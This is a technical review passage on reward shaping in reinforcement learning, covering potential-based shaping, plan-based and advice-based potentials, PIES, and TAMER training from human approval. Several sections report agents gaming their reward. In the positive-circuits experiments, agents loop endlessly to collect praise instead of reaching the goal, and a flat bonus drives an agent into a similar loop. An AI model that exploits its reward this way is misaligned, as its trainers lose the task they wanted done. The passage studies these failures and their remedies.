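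On average over 100 trials with two samples per action, the unrestricted rewards beat the learned leaf evaluations at every depth from one to four, and brought the agent close to the best possible behaviour each time. Using V* at the leaves worked better with one move of lookahead than with three, because the deeper tree added more sampling error than it removed.

The UCT experiments used reliable moves to separate search control bias from errors due to chance. The planner simulated 100 paths per decision, each up to 15 moves long, and each result averaged 50 trials. Again the unrestricted rewards led to near-optimal behaviour at every depth, and leaf evaluations helped less with 15 moves of lookahead than with 5. At depth 5, a leaf evaluation tuned to the planner was a more useful hint than V*, even though V* gives the exact value of every state.

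Sorg's dissertation, *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011), repeated the comparison in the board game Othello, scoring a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Both types of reward scored the board by adding up a learned weight for each square, counted as positive or negative depending on who held it. The potential-based reward subtracted the previous board's score from the new board's, while the unrestricted reward used the new board's score without subtracting. The agent played black against a fixed opponent that planned equally far ahead using the ordinary win-or-lose reward.

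| Lookahead | Unrestricted reward compared with leaf evaluations |
|---|---|
| 2 moves | No better |
| 16 moves | Better than all of them |
| 32 moves | No significant difference between the best of each |

The agent with 16 moves of lookahead and an unrestricted reward also scored about 0.94 against the two-move opponent. The two-move agent, using a leaf evaluation learned from a million games of self-play, scored 0.88 against the same opponent. Sorg suspects that at 32 moves, 100 simulated paths were too few for either approach to overcome the search control bias. The advantage of unrestricted rewards is therefore fairly narrow, appearing when the search is deep enough to go wrong but not so deep that neither approach can overcome the bias.

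Unrestricted rewards can also make up for a faulty model. In another of Sorg's experiments, an agent searched for food in three corridors using a map that left out the walls between them. With an adjustable reward, the agent eventually performed optimally at every lookahead tested, although the bad map made learning more than ten times slower.

A person would struggle to write such a reward by hand, because it has to offset the errors of one particular planner. It would also need retuning if the planner were later given more planning time. A potential is safer in that case, because its influence fades as the planner looks further ahead.

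### When the agent cannot see everything

Short lookahead is a bigger handicap when the agent does not know exactly what state it is in. Researchers model this as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The agent holds a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state, and updates it after every observation. Planning has to cover possible observations as well as actions, so the search tree grows faster and the agent cannot look as far ahead with the same computation. Gathering information often reduces reward now and increases it only later, beyond the planning horizon.

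Eck, Soh and colleagues (2013), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs*, applied the same shaping formula to beliefs instead of states. This lets a person hint that it is good to be sure of something, which a potential on states cannot express.

The researchers tested the idea on RockSample, a standard problem in which a robot on a grid checks rocks of unknown quality. The robot earns 10 for sampling a good rock, loses 10 for sampling a bad one, and earns 10 for leaving the grid. With a short lookahead, it tends to take the certain 10 for leaving and abandon the rocks. The researchers designed three potentials. One rewarded certainty about the rocks, another rewarded being close to a rock the robot was unsure of, and the third ranked being sure about the rocks ahead of leaving.

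All three improved the task reward at the shortest lookaheads, and none made it significantly worse at any lookahead. The third helped by far the most. It is close to what an onlooker might say ("don't leave until you've checked the rocks"), and it addresses the specific mistake a short-sighted planner makes here.

Fischer and Taş (2020), in *Information Particle Filter Tree*, used a potential that needs no knowledge of the task. Their program measures how concentrated the belief is by the negative of its entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. It represents each belief by a small set of sample states, 20 in most tests, and runs Monte Carlo tree search over these sets.

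In their main test, Light Dark, the agent moves along a line and must stop at position 0. It earns 100 for stopping there, and loses 100 for stopping anywhere else and 1 for each move. Its position readings are accurate only near a light at position 10, so it usually has to move away from the goal to visit the light first. In Laser Tag, the agent hunts a moving target in a grid with obstacles. Each planner had one second per move, and the table gives the average task reward over 1,000 runs. PFT-DPW is the planner that Fischer and Taş extended, and POMCPOW is another leading planner.

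| Problem | Shaped, with discount | Shaped, without discount | PFT-DPW | POMCPOW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light Dark, steps of 1 or 10 | 55.4 | 58.2 | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Light Dark, steps of 1 or 3 | 27.8 | 34.8 | 33.9 | −2.6 |
| Continuous Light Dark, steps of 1 or 10 | 38.4 | 35.7 | −33.1 | −8.5 |
| Continuous Light Dark, steps of 1 or 3 | 32.3 | 35.9 | −19.6 | −2.9 |
| Laser Tag | −8.9 | −9.0 | −12.0 | −9.9 |

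In the continuous versions, which have noisier readings and imprecise moves, the planner failed without shaping and succeeded with it. In the simpler versions, shaping helped little or not at all, and with steps of 1 or 3 the discounted form did clearly worse than the planner without shaping. The gain in Laser Tag was also small. Fischer and Taş explain that looking for the target already gathers information.

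Only the discounted form is potential-based, so dropping γ removes the guarantee, as the previous section showed. The undiscounted form still did better in three of the five problems. The guarantee covers unlimited planning, and a planner limited to one second is far from that case. In a test of the undiscounted form, performance was steady when the weight on the information reward was between 60 and 120. Much lower weights left the agent performing like PFT-DPW, and higher ones made it put collecting information ahead of the task.

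Other programs derive potentials from general features of a problem. Saborío and Hertzberg's *Towards Domain-independent Biases for Action Selection in Robotic Task-planning under Uncertainty* (2018) guides a tree search with little more than a specification of the goal. Kim, Lim and colleagues' *Reward Shaping for Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) adds potentials to the search of an agent that is uncertain how its world works. These potentials require no prior knowledge of the actual environment and significantly improved learning on standard benchmarks.

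### Potentials taken from a plan

Of the potentials described so far, programs learned those for the mazes and Othello, researchers designed those for RockSample, and formulas produced the rest. None came from a person watching an agent. A rough plan is closer to what a person might offer, because people can often list the main stages of a task even when they can't assign a number to each state. Experiments with plans have mostly used agents that learn, not limited planners, but potentials built from plans could serve equally well as leaf evaluations.

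Grześ and Kudenko (2008), in *Plan-based Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning*, described a maze in STRIPS, a notation that lists what each action requires and what it changes. For example, taking a flag requires being in the same room. A program called Graphplan turned this description into a plan. Each state's potential is the number of the plan step it belongs to. For the corridor, a plan to move right four times would give Φ(i) = i. If the agent leaves the plan, it keeps the potential of the last step it reached, so it can explore without a penalty.

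The maze contained six flags, and the reward at the exit was proportional to the number collected. An agent could easily settle into leaving early with only one. Without shaping, SARSA did not learn to collect more than one flag in any of ten runs. With shaping based on the plan, it learned to collect all six in some runs. DynaQ, which also learns a model and trains on experience simulated with it, averaged 5.4 flags without shaping and collected all six in every run with the plan.

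Grześ and Kudenko also solved a simplified version of the whole maze and used the resulting values as potentials. These values are a good guide everywhere, even off the planned route, yet SARSA did worse with them than with cruder hints. The agent pursued many promising routes and learned none of them well before it settled for a short one. In one run it visited 202 of the simplified states in the first 50 episodes, compared with 106 with the single plan. As with UCT, a narrower hint helped a limited agent more than fuller information about value.

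The plans did not have to be perfect, but some mistakes did more harm than others:

- When the plan missed a shortcut between two rooms, the agents found it and did well.
- When the plan relied on a door that did not exist, SARSA failed, while DynaQ came close to the best solution.
- When the plan left out a flag, only DynaQ with the plan-based potential improved on the plan.
- When the plan collected the flags in an inefficient order, only DynaQ improved on it, and only with an additional potential for each flag collected.

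All these potentials leave the best policy unchanged, so the agents failed only because they ran out of time to recover. Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko (2016), in *Overcoming incorrect knowledge in plan-based reward shaping*, note that a flawed plan can be worse than none. Their agent tracks how often it finds each flag where the plan puts it. If it finds a flag there too rarely, it searches the room systematically and corrects the plan. This agent did better than one that kept the wrong plan, but its search needs a simulator that can return it to earlier positions.

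Schubert, Oguz and Toussaint (2021), in *Plan-Based Relaxed Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Tasks*, give up policy invariance to make a plan more useful. Potential-based shaping subtracts the reward for progress when the agent retreats, so the amounts may cancel over a few early attempts and leave the agent with no sign of which direction was better. Schubert and colleagues reward the agent for being far along the plan and never subtract that reward. They guarantee only that an optimal agent ends up where it would have under the task reward, possibly by a different route.

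The researchers' main test was a simulated robot that had to push a box across a table, with random movements in 10% of time steps. They made the plan by hand for a noise-free version of the task, so the robot could not simply follow it. They trained 40 agents with each method. With the relaxed reward, some agents succeeded consistently after about 300 practice episodes. With a potential built from the same plan, or with no shaping, none did even after 1,500. In an easier pushing task, most agents with the relaxed reward succeeded, but only one of the 40 with a potential did.

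The weaker guarantee requires a reward of 1 for every step spent at the goal, a reward of at most some Δ below 1 for every step elsewhere, and a discount factor above Δ^(1/(t₀ − 1)), where t₀ is the number of moves needed to reach the goal. If cell 4 of the corridor gave a reward of 1 on every move for as long as the agent stayed there, bonuses of up to 0.5 elsewhere would be safe for any γ above 0.5^(1/3), or about 0.79. In the original corridor, the episode ends at the goal, so the agent can't keep collecting rewards there. At γ = 0.9, collecting 0.5 per move forever gives a discounted return of 5, while walking to the goal gives at most about 2.1, so the agent would never reach the goal.

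## Turning arbitrary and changing advice into shaping

A person watching an agent in the corridor is likely to say "go right here" or "not that way". She won't assign a number to every cell, and a few minutes later she may want to take some of her advice back. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, set out three requirements for a method that could use hints like these:

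- It accepts any advice, expressed as a reward for whatever actions the adviser favours.
- It leaves the best policy unchanged, even if the advice is bad.
- It speeds up learning when the advice is good.

A flat bonus meets the first requirement but not the second, and ordinary potential-based shaping does the reverse. A method published in 2015 seemed to meet all three requirements, but in 2020 Behboudian and colleagues found a mistake in its proof.

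### Potentials that change during learning

The original proof of policy invariance assumed that potentials stay fixed, which would rule out an adviser who changes her mind. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, showed that potentials can change as long as the agent uses the right version of each one:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t and t′ are the times when the agent arrived in s and s′. When the agent leaves a state, it gives up the same potential that it gained on entering, even if the state's potential has changed in between. The terms cancel as before, and the shaping rewards still add up to minus the potential of the starting state.

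Suppose the agent moves from cell 1, which has a potential of 0, to cell 2, which has a potential of 1, and earns 0.9. While it is in cell 2, the adviser changes her mind and lowers that cell's potential to 0. The agent must still lose 1 when it leaves, because that was the potential when it arrived. If the program used the new potential, the agent would lose nothing and keep the 0.9. An adviser who kept changing her mind could then create the kind of loop that trapped the bicycle.

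Devlin and Kudenko proved that an agent's policy can settle even if its potentials never do, though some researchers had thought the potentials had to settle first. They demonstrated this with random potentials that kept changing. They also showed that when potentials change, shaping is no longer equivalent to setting initial value estimates, because estimates set at the start cannot reflect what the adviser says later. Changing potentials can therefore influence what the agent explores throughout training.

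The same rule applies when a designer fades shaping out. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the fading weight w must go inside the potential, giving γw′Φ(s′) − wΦ(s), where w′ is the weight on arrival in s′. Multiplying the whole shaping reward by the current weight breaks the guarantee. For example, if cell 2 has a potential of 2 and the weight drops from 1 to 0.9 during the agent's visit, the agent gains 1.8 on entering and loses 1.62 on leaving, after discounting, so it keeps 0.18 from the visit.

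### Learning a potential from advice

Shaping with changing potentials still requires a source for those potentials, and people who give advice about actions don't supply them. As an earlier section showed, giving a potential to the recommended action alone can backfire, because the agent loses that potential when it takes the action. The adviser could avoid this by also setting potentials for what comes next, but would need to know how the environment works.

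Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, proposed that the agent learn the potential itself. Their method, dynamic potential-based advice, starts from an advice reward A(s, a), such as +1 for every move right. It looks for a potential whose shaping reward comes out equal to A. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It takes action a in state s, arrives in s′ and chooses its next action a′.
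2. It updates a second value function, Φ, which treats the advice with its sign reversed as a reward: Φ(s, a) ← Φ(s, a) + β[−A(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)], where β is a step size.
3. It computes the shaping reward γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), using the new version of Φ for the first term and the old version for the second.
4. It adds this to the task reward and updates its ordinary action values, Q, with the total.

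Because the sign of the advice is reversed, Φ(s, a) equals −A(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′) on average once Φ has settled. Rearranging shows that the shaping reward, γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), equals the advice, A(s, a), on average.

Suppose the adviser gives +1 for every move right in the corridor and the agent always goes right. Φ for moving right settles at −1 in cell 3, −1.9 in cell 2, −2.71 in cell 1 and −3.44 in cell 0. The shaping reward for moving from cell 2 to cell 3 is then 0.9 × (−1) + 1.9 = 1, which matches the adviser's +1.

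Harutyunyan and colleagues tested dynamic potential-based advice on a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner, where the advice rewarded every move right or down. An agent that received this advice as a flat bonus found a loop and got worse at reaching the goal with training. With dynamic potential-based advice, the agent learned significantly faster than it did without advice. In a cart-pole task, the advice rewarded pushing the cart towards the side where the pole was leaning. The new method beat the flat bonus and two other forms of shaping, and the agent learned to balance the pole reliably after about 30 episodes.

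### The flaw in the proof

As with fixed potentials for actions, the agent has to add the potential back before comparing actions. Harutyunyan and colleagues added up the shaping rewards, starting from the first step of training, and found that −Φ₀(s, a) was left over, where Φ₀ is the initial potential. They concluded that the agent should add back Φ₀. If Φ starts at zero everywhere, the agent has nothing to add back and can choose the action with the highest Q.

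Behboudian and colleagues showed that this holds only for the first action the agent ever takes. For a decision at time t, the sum must start at t, which leaves −Φₜ(s, a), so the agent must add back the current potential. Starting Φ at zero is not enough, because Φ changes as soon as the agent receives advice.

Cell 3 of the corridor, where the agent should move right into the goal, shows how much this matters. The table uses the settled values of Φ from the example above:

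| Cell 3 | Move right | Move left |
|---|---|---|
| Value in the original task | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Current potential Φ | −1.00 | −1.71 |
| Value learned with shaping | 2.00 | 2.52 |
| Value after adding Φ back | 1.00 | 0.81 |

An agent that follows the 2015 rule compares 2.00 with 2.52 and turns away from the goal. This is expected because the method aims to make the shaping reward equal the advice, so once Φ has settled, the agent maximises the task reward plus a flat bonus. In the grid experiment, the agent may have avoided the loop only because Φ had not settled within the 100 episodes of training.

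The 2015 experiments all used helpful advice, so they did not test whether an agent could recover from bad advice. Behboudian and colleagues tested this on a 2-by-2 grid, where reaching the goal gave a reward of 1 and the adviser gave +1 for every move away from it. In results averaged over 50 runs, the agent with dynamic potential-based advice never settled on the best policy. Raising the initial share of random actions from 10% to 30% or 50% did not help. An agent that added back the current potential did find the best policy.

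The corrected method is safe, but it fails the third requirement. On the same small grid, when the adviser rewarded moves towards the goal, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice.

Behboudian and colleagues trace this to a delay. The shaping rewards that built up Q came from older versions of Φ, while the correction uses the latest one. Suppose the agent in the corridor moves right from cell 2 for the first time, with every estimate at 0 and β = 0.5. The shaping reward is 0, because Φ was 0 when the agent chose the move, so Q stays at 0. But the advice of +1 lowers Φ(2, right) to −0.5. The next time the agent is in cell 2, it compares 0 − 0.5 for moving right with 0 for moving left, so it prefers left despite the advice. Positive advice keeps lowering Φ until Φ settles, so the recommended actions keep looking worse than they are.

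### Using the advice only to choose actions

Behboudian and colleagues' own method, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The agent learns Q from the task reward only. It also learns Φ from the reversed advice, as before, but uses it only when choosing an action. Apart from occasional random exploration, it picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

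where the weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0. Subtracting Φ makes recommended actions more attractive, because Φ is negative where the advice is positive. The constant C sets how many episodes the advice lasts.

PIES is a form of policy shaping. After C episodes, the agent ignores the advice and acts on Q alone, so it converges to the best policy under the same conditions as an agent that never had an adviser. This guarantee doesn't depend on any terms cancelling. The agent must still explore enough after that point, since it may have spent its early episodes in the wrong part of the environment.

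Until the weight ξ has fallen far enough, advice can mislead a PIES agent just as a bonus can. With the values in the table, the agent in cell 3 compares 1 + ξ for moving right with 0.81 + 1.71ξ for moving left. It turns back when ξ is above about 0.27, the same threshold at which a flat bonus for moving right became harmful. If C is 50, the agent starts to prefer the goal in the 38th episode.

This risk comes from learning the advice as a value function, but doing so also lets Φ in PIES account for advice the agent can expect to receive later. A hint about cell 2 therefore affects what the agent does in cell 0. Some earlier methods instead add an adviser's immediate judgement of each action to the agent's preferences.

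On the 2-by-2 grid, PIES found the best policy despite the bad advice. With good advice it learned slightly faster than an unadvised agent, which needed only a few episodes anyway. The benefit was clearer on the 20-by-20 grid and in cart-pole, where Behboudian and colleagues used the same kind of helpful advice as in 2015. In both tasks, PIES learned faster than both the unadvised agent and the corrected version of dynamic potential-based advice. The comparison left out the original version, which had also sped up learning when the advice was good.

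### Choosing how fast the advice fades

Behboudian and colleagues chose C separately for each experiment, trying several values and keeping the one that gave the best learning curve. On the small grid, they used C = 5 for the bad advice and C = 50 for the good advice. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't match C to it. If C is too large, bad advice wastes many episodes, and if it is too small, good advice disappears before it has helped much. So PIES met the second and third requirements with settings that depended on whether the advice was good, which the agent was supposed to work out for itself.

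*Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (Satsangi and Behboudian, 2023) makes the same objection and replaces the schedule with a choice. At the start of each episode, the agent decides whether to act on its advice values or on Q. It then records the return from the task reward. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, a repeated choice between options with unknown payoffs.

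Standard bandit methods assume that each option's average reward stays the same. But acting on Q earns poor rewards at first and better ones as the agent learns, so a method that favours whatever has earned the most so far may follow mediocre advice for too long. Satsangi and Behboudian illustrate this with two options. One always gives an average reward of 0.5, like an adviser with fixed knowledge. The other starts at 0 and improves by 0.01 each time the agent chooses it, up to a limit of 0.05, 0.25, 0.75 or 0.95. A simple method that usually picks the option with the best average so far kept choosing the constant one, even when the other would eventually have given almost twice the reward.

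They propose three rules that allow for this improvement:

- Lazy PIES chooses between the two options at random until the average return from following the advice falls below the average return from acting on Q. It then drops the advice for good.
- Racing PIES also chooses at random, but it predicts future returns and drops the advice only when an optimistic estimate for the advice is below a pessimistic estimate for Q.
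- UCB-PIES always picks the option with the higher optimistic estimate.

The last two rules predict future returns with small neural networks that can't produce a falling curve. None of the rules requires knowing in advance whether the advice is good.

Satsangi and Behboudian tested the rules on a 20-by-20 grid, where reaching the goal earned 100 and each step cost 0.1. With advice to move towards the goal, all three learned faster than an unadvised agent. With advice to move away from it, Lazy PIES dropped the advice almost immediately, while the other two lost some time before recovering.

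The most realistic test used advice that was well meant but wrong. The adviser rewarded moves to the right, which led to a nearby exit worth only 5. The simple bandit method kept following this advice because the small reward was easy to reach. UCB-PIES found the best policy almost as quickly as an agent without advice, while Racing PIES took longer.

These results answer the objection to some extent. Satsangi and Behboudian compared their rules with unadvised agents and simpler bandit methods, so it is unclear how the rules would compare with a well-chosen fading schedule. The predictions also assume that returns never get worse with practice, and that following one option doesn't affect the returns from the other. They call both assumptions strong. The second fits poorly with the purpose of advice, because following good advice is supposed to improve Q. The first would fail if an adviser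 became careless or confused, and an agent that had already dropped her advice would not notice if it later improved.

### Replay buffers, learned critics and reward normalisation

Most proofs in this area describe an agent that uses each experience once and keeps its estimates in a table. Modern systems often store past moves in a replay buffer and train on them many times. They also estimate values with neural networks, called critics, and rescale rewards to a convenient range. Bahrpeyma's review of changing rewards examines how these practices affect the guarantees.

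A replay buffer causes trouble when the potential changes after the program has stored a move. The designer has several options, none of which solves the problem completely:

| What the program does with a stored move | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Keeps both potentials from the time of the move | The shaping reward stays correct, but the critic trains on a mixture of old and new potentials |
| Recalculates both with the current potential | The shaping is valid for that potential, but the critic's target changes with every revision |
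| Recalculates only the potential of the state reached | The terms no longer cancel, so the guarantee is lost |
| Freezes the potential for a while and clears the buffer before changing it | The problems mostly disappear between changes, but the agent throws away experience |

Bahrpeyma found no controlled study that compares these options. The system described earlier, which builds potentials with a vision-language model, recalculates the rewards in its buffer whenever it updates the potential. Bahrpeyma therefore lists the system's policy invariance as claimed rather than confirmed. Algorithms that train only on fresh experience don't need to recalculate stored rewards, but their critics still have to adapt to a changing reward.

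Policy invariance does not ensure that a neural network will find the best policy. If the potential comes from a learned critic, each affects the other during training, and existing convergence proofs cover this only for agents that use tables. A network that learns a potential also may not output zero at the end of an episode, so the designer has to impose that value. Algorithms that add up rewards over several moves before updating must use the correct pair of potentials for each move.

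Normalisation can change the size of the shaping reward relative to the task reward, and Bahrpeyma suggests monitoring the two separately. Dividing every reward by the same fixed number leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but many programs divide by a running estimate that changes during training. The potential the agent gains on entering a state may then be divided by a different number from the potential it loses on leaving, which is the same error as putting a fading weight outside the potential.

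PIES avoids most of these problems because the advice never enters the task reward. A stored move keeps its original reward, and Q has the same target throughout training. If the adviser changes her mind, only Φ is out of date, and its influence eventually fades to zero. However, the guarantee is weaker because it applies only once that influence is gone.

### Programmed advisers

The advisers in all these experiments were programs. Most were a line or two of code that rewarded certain actions, and in Satsangi and Behboudian's tests on cart-pole and the video game Pong, a trained neural network rewarded the learner for copying its moves. The learners improved faster with this help. But a program can judge every move instantly and never contradicts itself, while a person comments on only a few moves, often late. Dynamic potential-based advice and PIES would both treat the person's silence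 as advice worth 0, the same as a neutral opinion.

At least one trial has used live advisers. In *Shaping Mario with Human Advice*, Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues let people advise a Mario-playing agent as it learned, using potential-based shaping designed for live feedback. It was a demonstration for conference visitors, who could compare the agent with an unadvised one. Bahrpeyma's review, which doesn't claim to be exhaustive, includes no method that adds live human feedback to the task reward.

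Live feedback also makes the theory harder to apply. If a person's hints depend on how well the agent is currently doing, so does any potential a program derives from them. Bahrpeyma warns that policy invariance may then hold only for a larger problem whose states include the agent's current policy, and that a designer should not assume it for the original task. For live feedback, the review recommends advice that influences the choice of action and fades over time, as in PIES, rather than a learned model of the person's rewards.

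## Planning to maximise human approval

Potentials and PIES both protect a task reward from bad advice, but in some systems there is no task reward and a trainer's approval is the only feedback the agent receives. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes one such system, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). The trainer watches the agent and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. TAMER learns to predict these key presses and always takes the action with the highest predicted approval.

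TAMER chooses each action using only the human approval predicted for that action. A planner could use the same predictions as a reward function and also consider the approval predicted for later actions. In later experiments, planning this way often stopped the agent from doing what the trainer wanted.

### How TAMER learns from key presses

People take time to react. In the Mountain Car test, the agent acts about every 0.15 seconds, so it has usually taken another action by the time the trainer presses a key. TAMER therefore divides the credit for each key press among recent actions, according to how likely it is that the trainer was responding to each one.

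For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed that the delay was equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. If a key press arrives just as a move ends, the shares are:

| Move | When it was on screen | Share of the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Latest | 0 to 0.15 seconds ago | 0% |
| One earlier | 0.15 to 0.30 seconds ago | 25% |
| Two earlier | 0.30 to 0.45 seconds ago | 37.5% |
| Three earlier | 0.45 to 0.60 seconds ago | 37.5% |

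The agent then updates its model of the trainer, Ĥ(s, a), which predicts how much approval action a will get in state s. The model is a weighted sum of features describing the state and action. When the trainer presses a key, the agent averages the features of the recent moves using the shares above, compares the model's prediction with the feedback, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. If the trainer presses nothing, the agent leaves the model unchanged, because she may have looked away or be satisfied.

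The agent picks the action with the highest Ĥ(s, a), which is the same as maximising reward with a discount factor of 0. Knox and Stone justify this by pointing out that the trainer has already thought about the future. A trainer who praises a move to the right in the corridor does so because it leads to the goal, so her feedback is closer to an action value, Q, than to an ordinary reward.

The agent can explore without random moves. If the trainer keeps punishing an action, the approval the agent predicts for it eventually falls below that of another action, and the agent tries that one instead. This works only if the trainer knows of a better action.

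Human feedback gave TAMER agents a fast start, but it didn't take them as far as long practice with a task reward could. Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and 19 trained agents on Mountain Car. At least a quarter of the trainers for each task could not program. By their third game, the Tetris agents cleared about 66 lines on average, while a Sarsa agent that learned from the game's score reached only about 30 after hundreds of games. The best programs at the time cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game, but they needed thousands of games of practice. On Mountain Car, TAMER agents did better than a well-tuned Sarsa agent for the first five attempts and about equally well after that.

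### Planning while the trainer is still teaching

Knox and Stone later built VI-TAMER to find out what happens when an agent looks further ahead. It keeps TAMER's model of the trainer, treats the predictions as rewards, and plans with value iteration. The program needs to know how actions change the state, but nobody gives it a task reward. It runs four threads at once:

- The main thread chooses the action with the highest predicted approval plus discounted value of the next state. It stores the state and action with a label of 0, acts, and waits for the next time step.
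- The interface thread waits for key presses. When one arrives, it adds a share of the feedback to the label of each recent move.
- The modelling thread takes each move that is too old to receive any more credit, uses its label to update the predictions, and deletes it from the list of recent moves.
- The planning thread sweeps through all the states again and again, updating their values with the latest predictions.

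In the main experiments, the agent moved every 0.8 seconds through a grid of 30 cells. The planning thread swept the grid every 0.02 seconds, or about 40 times per move. If the trainer praised a move, the values of cells several steps away rose almost at once, so the agent could head for the praised move from places where it had received no feedback.

Because of this speed, VI-TAMER's behaviour in the experiments was never more than a few moves behind the best policy for its current predictions. If it did badly at the task, the cause was therefore what it was maximising, not its planning.

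### Why a far-sighted agent avoids the goal

Knox and Stone predicted that far-sighted agents would fail at tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal. They call this the positive circuits problem, and the argument for it has three premises:

- People give more positive reward than negative.
- Most tasks contain loops, which bring the agent back to a state it has already visited.
- Reaching the goal ends the episode, and all reward ends with it.

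If people are generous enough with praise, some loop will earn more praise than blame on each pass, and an agent that values the future highly will prefer the loop to the goal. Without discounting, the loop's value is infinite and exceeds any finite reward for reaching the goal. With discounting, its value is finite but often still large. At γ = 0.99, a loop that earns an average of 0.5 per step is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50.

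The bicycle that circled its starting point had the same problem, but its designers had written the bonus themselves. With human reward, the loop comes from the way people naturally praise, and they may not realise they are creating it.

There is good evidence that people give agents more positive feedback than negative. In the Sophie's Kitchen experiment, 16 of 18 trainers gave more praise than blame in the first quarter of training, when the agent was usually at its worst. Knox and Stone found that 45 of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents on Tetris or Mountain Car gave more positive reward than negative, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave more praise than punishment even though their agents couldn't clear ten lines a game.

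Even if a trainer's feedback is positive overall, the agent may not be able to gain reward by going in a loop, because she might punish every step backwards as strongly as she praises every step forwards. But the punishment has to nearly match the praise. Suppose a trainer in the corridor gives +1 for each move right and −0.5 for each move left. A TAMER agent goes right in every cell and reaches the goal. A planner with γ = 0.99 that has reached cell 3 gets 1 for entering the goal, or (−0.5 + 0.99) / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 24.6 for moving left and right forever, so it turns back.

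With this feedback, the agent avoids the goal whenever γ is above about 0.82. To get a planner with γ = 0.99 into the goal, the trainer would have to raise the punishment for moving left to at least 0.97, or press the approval key about 25 times as the agent entered the goal. A potential would automatically cancel the agent's gain by penalising each retreat, but nothing ensures that a person's praise and blame cancel.

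### Tests in tasks that end at the goal

Knox and Stone first tested the prediction with models learned from the 19 earlier Mountain Car trainers. They kept each model fixed and used it to reward a new agent for 4,000 episodes, with discount factors ranging from 0 to 1. An episode ended after 400 steps if the car hadn't reached the top of the hill.

At γ = 1, the agents for all 19 models performed as badly as possible, never reaching the goal in their last 500 episodes. At γ = 0.99, the same was true for 18 of the 19. The agents were still good at maximising approval. For every model, the agent with γ = 1 collected more predicted approval per episode than the agent with γ = 0. Knox and Stone watched five of the agents trained at γ = 1, and all five were going in circles.

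The 19 people had trained agents that maximised only immediate approval, and might have given different feedback to an agent that also counted future approval. Knox and Stone therefore ran a new study with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each worker taught a simulated robot frog to find water in the 30-cell grid, where the shortest route took 19 moves. The program assigned each person an agent with a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Training stopped when the frog had reached the water five times or made 300 moves.

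Data from 42 trainers were usable. Success fell steadily as the discount factor γ rose. A significantly larger share of agents reached the water all five times at γ = 0 than at γ = 1 (p = 0.0006) or γ = 0.9 (p = 0.03). With only 7 to 10 trainers per group, the study could not show a difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7.

Trainers adapted to the discount factor. Everyone training a γ = 0 agent gave mostly positive reward, while most of those training agents with γ = 0.99 or 1 gave mostly negative reward. One trainer in the γ = 0.9 group said that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only punishment worked. At each discount factor, the agents that never reached the water had received a higher ratio of praise to punishment than any agent that reached it.

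Because the grid is small, Knox and Stone could check each trainer's reward model for profitable loops. They found at least one in 35 of the 42 models, or 83.3%. Even among trainers who gave mostly punishment, half had created one. The seven models without a profitable loop all came from trainers who gave less than 0.63 units of praise for each unit of punishment. The preview in the same article gives the overall figure as 86.6%, and Knox and Stone's *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* gives it as 66.7%. But the original report of the study, Knox and Stone's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, also gives the count as 35 out of 42.

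### Making the goal a way to earn more

A far-sighted agent avoids the goal because reaching it ends the praise. Knox and Stone removed this penalty for reaching the goal by making the task a continuing one. When the frog reached the water, the agent experienced this as a move back to the start and kept earning reward.

Suppose that entering cell 4 of the corridor returns the agent to cell 0. If the trainer gives +1 for each move right and −0.5 for each move left, walking to the goal repeatedly earns 1 per move, for a discounted total of 100 at γ = 0.99. Moving back and forth earns only about 25. If the trainer adds 1 to all her feedback, both totals rise by 100 and the agent still walks to the goal. In an episodic task, adding 1 would make moving back and forth even more attractive compared with reaching the goal.

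Knox and Stone repeated the frog study with this change and got usable data from 107 trainers. Agents with discount factors (γ) of 0, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99 now did about equally well, and those with γ = 0.99 had the highest rate of full success. Knox and Stone describe this as the first successful training of a far-sighted agent by human reward alone.

Even if a short-sighted agent does equally well, a far-sighted one may be useful because a trainer could convey the goal and leave the agent to work out the steps. A far-sighted agent could work out a route from a reward of +1 for reaching the water and 0 for everything else, while an agent with γ = 0 needs feedback on individual moves. However, many trainers said that they judged each move, and such feedback might convey only a route.

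Knox and Stone ran two tests of what the successful agents had learned. In one, they started the agents from each of ten cells off the best route, some of which the agents might never have visited. Of the 19 successful agents with γ = 0.99, 18 reached the water from all ten cells, and agents with lower discount factors did worse. However, an agent could pass this test by heading for the nearest part of the praised route, and agents in different groups may have had different amounts of experience with these cells.

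The other test blocked the best route two cells before the water, so the agent had to find another way round:

| Discount factor | Successful agents that still reached the water |
|---|---|
| Below 0.9 | None |
| 0.9 | 1 of 14 |
| 0.99 | 9 of 19 |
| 1 | 1 of 12 |

This is better evidence that some of the agents had learned where to go as well as how to get there, but more than half of the γ = 0.99 agents failed.

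### When the planner cannot update every state

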